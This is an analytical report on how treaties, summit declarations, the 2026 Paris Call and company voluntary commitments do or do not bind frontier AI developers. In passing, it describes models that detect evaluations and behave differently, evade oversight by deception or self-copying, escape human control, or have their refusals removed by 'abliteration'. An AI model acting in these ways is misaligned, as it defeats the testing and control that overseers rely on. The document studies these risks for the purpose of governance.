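# Can international institutions govern frontier AI companies? Treaties, declarations and soft law tested case by case

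## How an international rule reaches a private AI company

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all headquartered in the United States. People use their models in most countries, and a serious failure could do harm in many of them, so governments have looked for rules that work across borders. Since 2023 they have produced mainly declarations, voluntary pledges, scientific reports and testing institutes that depend on the companies' agreement. The Council of Europe also drew up a treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

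International law applies mostly to states. An AI company in San Francisco is subject to the laws of California, the United States and the other places where it does business, and an international rule changes the company's duties only when one of those legal systems adopts it.

### Treaties, declarations and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it, usually by ratification. The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), under which an agreement can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four criteria: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the agreement, and it is in writing. A company cannot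 be a party because it is neither a state nor an international organisation.

A declaration, in the sense relevant to AI, is a joint statement of aims or principles that creates no legal duty. Negotiators often choose the word to signal this, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China.

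Lawyers are still working out how to define non-binding international agreements. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, provisionally adopted a definition, which its chair presented to the full commission in June. Fife (2026) explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the term covers a written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect consequences, and such an agreement may still have binding effects under a country's own law. The committee excluded private entities, so the definition does not cover a pledge that companies sign alongside governments.

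Soft law covers norms, codes, declarations and pledges that are meant to guide conduct but that no court can enforce as they stand. It includes voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies. Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010), which is about states, places soft law on a spectrum between fully binding treaties and purely political positions, and argues that it carries weight because promises create expectations about future conduct. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) instead classifies rules by how precise they are, how strongly they oblige, and how much power they give a third party. On that scale, a binding treaty full of vague duties is partly soft. Legal form is the simpler test and the one used here, but a treaty that binds a state can still require very little of anyone.

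### One rule, followed to San Francisco

Suppose that sixty states negotiate a treaty with a single rule, that AI developers must report a serious incident within 15 days. Since the treaty binds states, its text would say something like "each party shall ensure that developers within its jurisdiction report". The negotiators would have to decide what counts as serious, whether the 15 days run from the incident or from its discovery, and whether an accident during internal testing counts. Even if they settle all this, the rule can still fail at six points: signature, ratification, national law, jurisdiction over the company, evidence and sanction. In this example, the company's home state is the United States, where it has its headquarters and whose orders it can least avoid.

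The president may decline to sign. If he signs a treaty that requires ratification, the United States is bound only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the United Nations convention, that duty ends once a state makes clear that it will not join. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States could plausibly attach a reservation for models in military use.

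Ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and some treaties stall there. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration said it would not seek ratification. Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides still kept to the treaty's terms voluntarily for several years. States can still follow a rule that fails at this point, provided each side can see what the other is doing and has its own reasons to continue.

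A ratified treaty does not automatically become law that American courts or agencies can enforce. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but held that the judgment was not enforceable domestic law without an act of Congress. Texas then executed the prisoner who had brought the case. American courts can enforce some treaties directly, but a duty on AI companies to report to an agency, with a penalty for failing to do so, would almost certainly need a statute.

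Establishing jurisdiction over the company seems easier than defining whom and what the statute covers, because the company's offices, staff and bank accounts are all within the state's reach. A threshold set in computing power could miss a capable model trained with less computing power. A law about "deployed" systems could leave out a model that the company uses only in-house.

Then the agency has to find out that an incident happened. The laboratory will usually know first, and may be the only one to know. Without power to demand logs and internal messages, officials depend on victims, whistleblowers and journalists. Even records may not be enough. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. The problem is harder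 for a rule about dangerous capabilities than for a 15-day deadline, which depends mainly on when the staff knew.

The last step is the sanction. If the penalty for missing a report does a company less harm than the bad publicity from filing on time, the company has a reason to pay and stay quiet. If the United States never enforces its own statute, the other parties to the treaty have a complaint against the United States, not against the company. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for a breach. If the breach is serious, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty, in some cases only by unanimous agreement. That remedy suits a reporting rule poorly, because it would lead to fewer reports. Negotiators can write in a better one, such as a tribunal or a loss of benefits, but states would have to accept it.

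### The same rule in a state with no frontier developer

If Chile signs and ratifies the treaty and its congress passes a good statute, it has passed three of the six points, but very little has changed for an AI company in San Francisco. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so if the United States has not joined, Chile can rely only on its own law.

A Chilean law can cover companies that offer services to people in Chile. How well Chile can enforce it depends on whether the company has an office, contracts or money there that a court can seize. The company's logs and engineers are in California, so Chile needs the cooperation of the company or of American authorities to reach them. If Chile imposes a fine and the company refuses to pay, an American court is unlikely to collect it, because courts in the United States have traditionally declined to enforce other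 countries' penal laws. Chile could block the service, but much of the harm would fall on its own users. The company could also leave the country before Chile acts. Companies have more to lose by leaving a large market, which is why the fines in the European Union's AI Act put more pressure on them than fines of the same size would in a Chilean statute.

A state without an AI developer gains more from the consent of the developer's home state than from its own. If the United States joined the treaty, Chile would benefit indirectly, because it could press Washington to enforce the treaty, and the treaty might oblige Washington to share the reports.

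International aviation rules also reach companies through national law, and the system works rather well. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, helps states agree on technical standards, which the states then write into their own regulations. ICAO describes itself as "not an international aviation regulator". It cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, and passengers have to take complaints about an airline to a national authority. A state can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but it mostly lacks a similar point of control over foreign AI models, which can answer users over the internet from wherever their servers are.

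### Why governments choose soft law anyway

Much of a declaration's appeal is that it requires no ratification and usually no national legislation. Abbott and Snidal write that soft arrangements are easier to reach, help states cope with uncertainty, intrude less on sovereignty and make compromise easier between parties that want different things. States that would refuse a treaty can sign a declaration, which is important for AI because a text without the United States or China would miss most of the major developers.

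Guzman and Meyer add two less obvious arguments for soft rules. First, breaking a hard rule provokes more retaliation and does more damage to a state's reputation, so hard rules deter more violations. But retaliation hurts both sides and a ruined reputation benefits nobody, so where states expect some violations anyway, a softer rule may leave them jointly better off. Second, when states are unsure whether today's rule will suit future conditions, they may want one that a leading state can depart from with little penalty, so that the rest follow and the rule is in effect amended. This fits AI well, since a threshold or a test can become outdated within a year. Amending a treaty is clumsier. Under the United Nations convention's default rule, a party that does not accept an amendment remains bound by the old text, so two versions apply at once. The drawback of soft rules is that the state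 best placed to change one on AI is the state with the most developers to protect.

Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, praises soft law as quick to revise, but one of his leading examples, the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, was updated five years later, in 2024. He makes a stronger case that soft law can lead to binding law. He traces requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019, and finds a similar path behind the Council of Europe's treaty. But Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, show that hard and soft law often work against each other. For example, a government that dislikes a proposed AI treaty could argue that an existing soft-law code makes it unnecessary.

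### Eight powers

It is more practical to ask which powers an instrument gives, and to whom, than what form it takes. The form is a poor guide to what anyone can do with the instrument. Most of the eight powers below are compulsory powers, meaning legal authority to make a company do something against its will. Established fields have versions of all eight.

1. **Compel information.** Makers of medical devices must report adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps them in a public database.
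2. **Gain access to unreleased models.** The nearest equivalent is review before sale: for higher-risk devices and new medicines, the FDA sees the evidence on safety and effectiveness before any customer can buy the product.
3. **Inspect premises and internal use.** Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites, measure the material and compare it with the state's accounts.
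4. **Set a binding limit.** Aviation authorities cap the hours that an airline pilot may fly.
5. **Stop a training run or release.** In March 2019 national authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and the FDA can halt a clinical trial before a drug reaches the market.
6. **Penalise.** An aviation authority can fine an airline or take away its licence to operate.
7. **Award compensation.** The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines liable for the death or injury of passengers in accidents on international flights, and families can sue in national courts.
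8. **Verify that other states comply.** ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, and the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The Montreal Convention is the most encouraging example for anyone who wants a treaty to reach companies, because it gives private people a claim against a private firm, though a national court must still hear the case. In these examples, only inspection and the checking of other states are done internationally, and the IAEA's inspectors enter with the state's consent.

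Powers also depend on one another. Rost rates the FDA's accountability regime for AI devices as strong because it combines information, a forum in which the maker must explain itself, and real consequences (recalls, label changes, withdrawal from the market). The rating is one analyst's judgment, and most of the devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, so it may not carry over to frontier models. But the same logic applies to the 15-day rule, because a power to fine goes unused if nobody can demand the logs.

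### What companies do about rules

Companies act before a rule reaches them through this chain. A regulatory strategy is a company's plan for dealing with rules, and each of the main strategies has a respectable explanation and a less flattering one.

| Strategy | Reason companies give | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying officials and legislators | Lawmakers lack technical knowledge, and a clumsy rule blocks useful products | Paid access crowds out the people who bear the risk |
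| Helping to draft codes and standards | Developers know which tests are feasible | The company picks a measure that it already meets |
| Signing some texts, or some chapters, and refusing others | Parts of a text are unclear or conflict with other law | The company gets credit for signing and avoids the costly duties |
| Choosing the venue, for example one national law in place of many state laws | Conflicting rules waste effort and confuse users | A weak rule displaces stricter ones, or a slow forum postpones them all |
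| Offering its own standard, such as a published safety framework | Regulators are slow, and a company can revise its policy in weeks | The company writes the duty, interprets it and can weaken it |
| Asking for binding rules | Careful companies should not lose business to careless ones | Heavy paperwork keeps smaller rivals out |

Complaints about conflicting rules have some basis in the United States, where Pasqua describes a patchwork that includes Colorado's AI Act of 2024, California's frontier AI law of 2025 and a presidential order of December 2025 that seeks to limit the states' authority. But rules can overlap without contradicting each other. A company that has to report the same incident to three offices has extra work, but it can still comply with all three rules. Slowness is also a real problem. Pasqua's example is a workplace safety convention of 1981 that many states have ratified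 only in recent years, and whose application to AI at work is still unclear. The argument from competition is strong when a rule binds a company but not its rival abroad, and much weaker when the rule applies to everyone who sells in the same market.

Among the critics, Pasqua warns that firms that regulate themselves may care more about their reputation than about compliance. His evidence is that the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group that publishes guidance, has no authority to supervise the companies meant to follow it. This shows that companies could break their promises, but he cites no record of them doing so. Companies' conduct is better evidence than either side's account of their motives. A company that objects only to conflicting rules should accept a single strict one when a legislature offers it, and a company that says regulators are too slow should be willing to let outsiders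 check its own faster standard.

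## Declarations by governments, from Bletchley in 2023 to the Paris Call in 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four large summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced at least one declaration, but none of these declarations created a legal duty for a state or a company. In November 2026 France added the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. A declaration can still have effects if governments do what they announced, and enough time has passed since the earlier summits to check whether they did.

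### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, leaving the decision to the companies. The most concrete promise applied to the governments themselves, which resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

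They largely kept that promise. At the summit Britain announced a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the known safeguards work. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it relies on published research and what companies choose to disclose because it carries no power to demand data from developers.

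The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, backing the creation of safety institutes. These are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate. An annex set out how the institutes might work together, and an international network of institutes began work that November. Sixteen companies signed a separate voluntary pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

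On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which China did not join. It was more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers mentioned models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also wanted to identify thresholds, the levels of capability at which the risk would be severe unless someone reduced it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

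Governments adopted no such thresholds in France in February 2025, so companies knew no more than they had in May 2024 about which capabilities governments would not tolerate. No signatory faced any consequences, and it is hard to see who could have complained, because the ministers had stated only an ambition to develop proposals.

### Paris in 2025, without the United States and Britain

France called its meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the new name as a move away from focusing only on safety and towards adopting AI. The summit's final text, published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), supports this reading. Its six priorities include access for poorer countries, jobs, market concentration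 and the environment. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in its call for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The paragraph on governance, quoted by ThePrint, lists safety alongside sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, and the signatories did not mention catastrophic harm.

At the summit, founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. Participants welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and agreed to create a network of observatories on AI and work. These initiatives may be useful, but they have little to do with how a frontier developer tests or releases a model.

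About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. GRIP's *From AI safety to AI action* gives exactly 60 signatories, and other counts differ by one or two.

A government spokesperson explained Britain's reasons, saying the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (The Guardian, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text. Britain also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Officials told the Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. A minister, Alex Norris, denied that the government was siding with Washington, according to eWeek.

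The United States had not explained its refusal to sign when HCAMag wrote. The closest it had come was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned of "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). That warning is a weak reason for refusing this particular statement, which regulated nothing, but it makes more sense as an objection to where such statements might lead. Britain had almost the opposite complaint, that the text contained too little about governance and security, and the wording alone gives that complaint some support.

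### New Delhi in 2026

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. By its close, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Its seven themes include access to computing power, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under another, secure and trusted AI, the signatories recognised the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. They also took note of several voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Like the Paris statement, the declaration contains no warning of catastrophic harm.

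The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that the United States rejects global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration without contradicting himself, because it required nothing of his government or of any American company. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier, because the New Delhi text is no clearer than the Paris statement on governance or national security. Perhaps the British government wanted good relations with India, or had decided that it gained nothing by staying outside a harmless text.

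### Did signatures grow as the content thinned?

Critics of the summits say that more governments signed as the texts came to contain less. This claim is easiest to test on catastrophic risk, the subject that brought governments to Bletchley Park. The summit texts can also be compared with a joint statement on the risks of frontier models, which 20 countries, including Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. They wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

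| Text | Signatories | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Explicit warning, no criteria |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Specific dangerous capabilities; hope of setting thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None; security is one theme of seven |
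| Joint statement at the UN, September 2026 | 20 countries | Serious risks to safety and security; possible institution and thresholds |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

The signatory counts fit the critics' claim. The two texts with the most signatories contain nothing on catastrophic risk, and the fewest states signed the Paris Call, which has the most detailed commitments.

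But the numbers are poor evidence that stronger content drove governments away. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley Park, whereas participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, so part of the rise came from wider invitations. The later texts also covered subjects that earlier ones had mostly left aside. For a government with no frontier developer and few data centres, a promise about access to computing power may matter more than a paragraph on models that copy themselves. And in 2023 the United States and China both signed an explicit warning of catastrophe, which was easy to accept because it set no criteria and imposed no duties.

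### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. That evening the French presidency, the Élysée, published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety pledges in Seoul, but in a separate document from governments. In Paris they endorsed the same text as governments, which places the Call outside the International Law Commission's draft definition of non-binding agreements.

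The published lists of signatories differ. According to dpa-AFX's German wire report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the Élysée's list on the evening of 9 November had six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the same six a day later, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. The leaders of those three states took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants that did not sign, or the three may have signed late. Six is the safer count for 9 November. The Call remains open, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration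 on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, Bengio's safety research organisation.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI is also missing from the published lists. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest frontier developers among the ten companies. Several others are in different businesses, such as Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes software for generating video presenters. Only Mistral and Cohere have their headquarters in one of the six states. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the meeting but made no commitment. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants, although the EU already has a binding law on AI models.

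The United States is willing to sign some declarations. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration is about protecting the chips, energy and infrastructure that developers need, rather than overseeing the developers.

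### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The signatories variously "commit", "agree", "recognise", "acknowledge" or "explore", and the choice of verb matters a great deal. The table lists the wording of each main clause alongside its limits.

| Subject | Who | Operative words | Qualifier or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | No deadline and no named drafter |
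| Publishing evaluation findings | Everyone | "agree to publish" | "Non-sensitive" findings only |
| National safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Depends on a national authority setting or recognising standards |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No deadline or required level of detail |
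| Independent evaluation | Developers | "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No action |
| Internal governance | Developers | "committed to working on" | No required outcome |
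| Incident alerts | Everyone | "recognize the value" | No duty to report a particular incident |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |

Five of these clauses are fairly plain promises: the framework, publication, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels. The clause on national standards has the strongest wording in the document, but it applies only where such standards exist.

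The common evaluation framework would cover dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of models that act more autonomously or escape human control. At present each company can choose its own tests, so low scores from two companies may mean different things. If every laboratory measured these dangers in the same way, a government could compare a model from OpenAI with one from Mistral. The signatories want to build on existing frameworks and on the international network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have not settled how uniform the framework must be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*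 (2026).

The signatories agree to publish findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A standard format could help outsiders considerably, and Global News suggests that it would cut through the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. Developers have good reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help the next person who tries. But nobody outside the company has a say over what counts as sensitive, so a developer could also withhold a result that is merely embarrassing by calling it sensitive. The listed contents, such as stress-test results and protocols for simulated attacks, are also only things the repository "could" contain.

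The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This adds a public promise to a legal duty in countries with demanding standards, but leaves signatories with nothing to comply with in countries that have no standards. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the commitment covers authorities that are not national, such as California's government or the European Commission's AI Office.

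The clause on independent evaluation has more qualifiers than any other. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where it is appropriate, in proportion to the risk, and in line with existing practices and arrangements. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes this as permission for "some independent testing", which is roughly accurate. A company that already gives a safety institute a few days with a new model could continue as before. It could also decide that a particular model does not need outside testing, and the text lets nobody else overrule that decision. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* reports that researchers want deep access in order to audit systems rigorously, while companies fear that too much openness would expose vulnerabilities or sensitive data. The companies'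 concern supports strict security rules for evaluators, but it is a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide whether an evaluation takes place.

Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This goes further than many rules that apply only once a model reaches customers, and it matters because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The commitment covers only what is "within their control", which excludes copies that other people run. A developer cannot switch off stolen copies, or copies downloaded after it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers also commit only to having these mechanisms, with no agreement on when to use them. Restrictions and pauses count as well as full shutdowns, so a developer might satisfy the clause with a tool that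 only limits what a model can do.

The clause on safeguards concerns the same downloaded copies. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research, but make no specific promises.

**Incident alerts.** The heading of this part of the Paris Call commits everyone to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the detail is weaker. Signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements so that they classify incidents in the same way and share timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Unlike a rule that gives a company 15 days to report, the Call sets no deadline that an official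 could enforce by pointing to a missed date, and it requires no office to receive reports.

Canada, Finland and Norway had signed the stronger statement at the UN seven weeks earlier, which called for exploring an institution that could enable verification. The Paris Call refers to a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably that statement. France had not signed what appears to be the same appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The wording in November may have been weaker so that France and ten companies would sign. The companies' signatures were also useful to governments, because a promise about shutdown mechanisms means little unless the companies that would build them are committed to it.

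**Whistleblower channels.** Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could be the most useful clause for obtaining evidence, because staff often know about an incident before any official does. Governments can also set up a channel without a company's permission. But most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. If one of them reported to a French or Canadian office, officials there might learn something important, but they could not stop the employer from dismissing or suing the employee, because American law would apply.

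The text is less firm in places than some accounts of it. ABC Color reports that policymakers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the text they only recognise the need for legal frameworks that do so. The missing promise to legislate is important because this is one of the few clauses that could eventually cost a company money.

### Whether the objection about teeth is fair

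The French AI safety group CeSIA says that the Paris Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. She also points out that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The companies that signed have not agreed on any test result that would oblige all of them to stop. Diario Huarpe adds that there are no sanctions or binding deadlines, and no international authority that could order a model's suspension. All of this is correct. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the statement, but that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up, and had failed before.

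Defenders of declarations can answer that earlier ones led to institutions that still exist. The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which no company controls and which summarizes the evidence for governments without their own experts. The summits helped to establish safety institutes, and the leaders in Seoul laid the basis for the network that the Paris Call's signatories now want to use. Before 2023, hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model. A treaty negotiation that began in the same month as the Bletchley summit might well have produced nothing by now.

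It is a slight overstatement to say that declarations created the institutes. Britain announced its institute a week before the Bletchley summit and built it from an existing task force. The United States announced its institute during the summit. The summits gave both governments a deadline and an audience, but no one can say how soon they would have acted otherwise. There is a stronger case that declarations created the report and the network, which needed several governments to agree.

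The report, the institutes and the network are also limited as evidence for the Paris Call, because governments could set them up with their own money and staff. The thresholds promised in Seoul, which required governments to agree on limits for companies, never appeared. If this pattern holds, the signatories will probably deliver the whistleblower channels and some form of public repository. The clause on independent evaluation is the least likely to make a company do anything new. According to Libnanews, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent in his country's G20 presidency in 2027, and that presidency would be a natural occasion to ask for results.

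### The eight powers

None of these declarations confers any of the eight powers, though the Paris Call has provisions related to four of them. In it, developers promise to disclose information, to support outside evaluation and to be able to stop a training run. But no official can compel disclosure, no evaluator has a right of access to an unreleased model, and the developers alone decide whether to stop a run. Governments also recognise a need for clearer law on compensation, but this gives an injured person no claim.

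The texts contain no comparable provisions for inspecting premises, setting binding limits or imposing penalties. No version of the Paris Call provides for checking that other states comply, although the French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits the word. The clause on national standards is the most plausible route from the Paris Call to a real power. A signatory could write demanding standards into its own law and enforce them with inspections and fines, though its parliament could have done this without the Paris Call.

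## Company pledges in Washington and Seoul and the G7 reporting questionnaire

Some of the companies that signed the Paris Call had been making safety promises to governments for more than three years. Researchers have compared the commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 with what the companies did afterwards.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in a second round that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

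The most specific commitments are about testing and reporting. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies would "red-team" their models, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, with help from outside experts. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. They would also publish a report on every significant new model, including its limitations and safety tests. Other commitments, such as "protecting children" and helping to solve society's greatest challenges, are so broad that almost any company could claim to meet them.

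The companies limited these pledges to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. On one reading, the comparison is always with the best model on the market, so a company that only catches up with its rivals has promised nothing about its new model. The version for the September group instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which is a better test for companies that trail their rivals. Under either version, a model that is more dangerous in only one field, such as biology, might not count as more powerful "overall".

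The White House named nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS on the day of the announcement, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. President Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments alone.

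### What sixteen companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company scored one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers used documents gathered by 31 December 2024 and excluded press reports and leaks. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

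The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | What the researchers looked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external tests that cover all the listed risks | 35% |
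| Information sharing | Exchanges with other companies and with governments, beyond public documents | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity, a programme against insider threats, limits on staff access | 17% or 23% |
| Reports by outsiders | Rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images | 92% |
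| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, uses and test results | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Safety research, privacy, child protection, empowered safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Useful research, training and public education | 35% |

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary, where they count Palantir among eleven companies with no points, but their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The commitment ranks last with either average. Apart from Palantir, the highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, with two points out of three each. This should worry governments, because a hostile state or criminal group that stole a model's weights could run the model without any of the developer's monitoring.

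The score for marking content is high partly because it includes companies to which the commitment did not apply. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these received full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had committed to publish reports on their models, but not to publish evidence for the other seven commitments. They also have good reasons to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. But a company can disclose that it has a programme against insider threats without explaining how the programme works, as Anthropic did. For each of the three security indicators, at least one company had found something it could safely publish.

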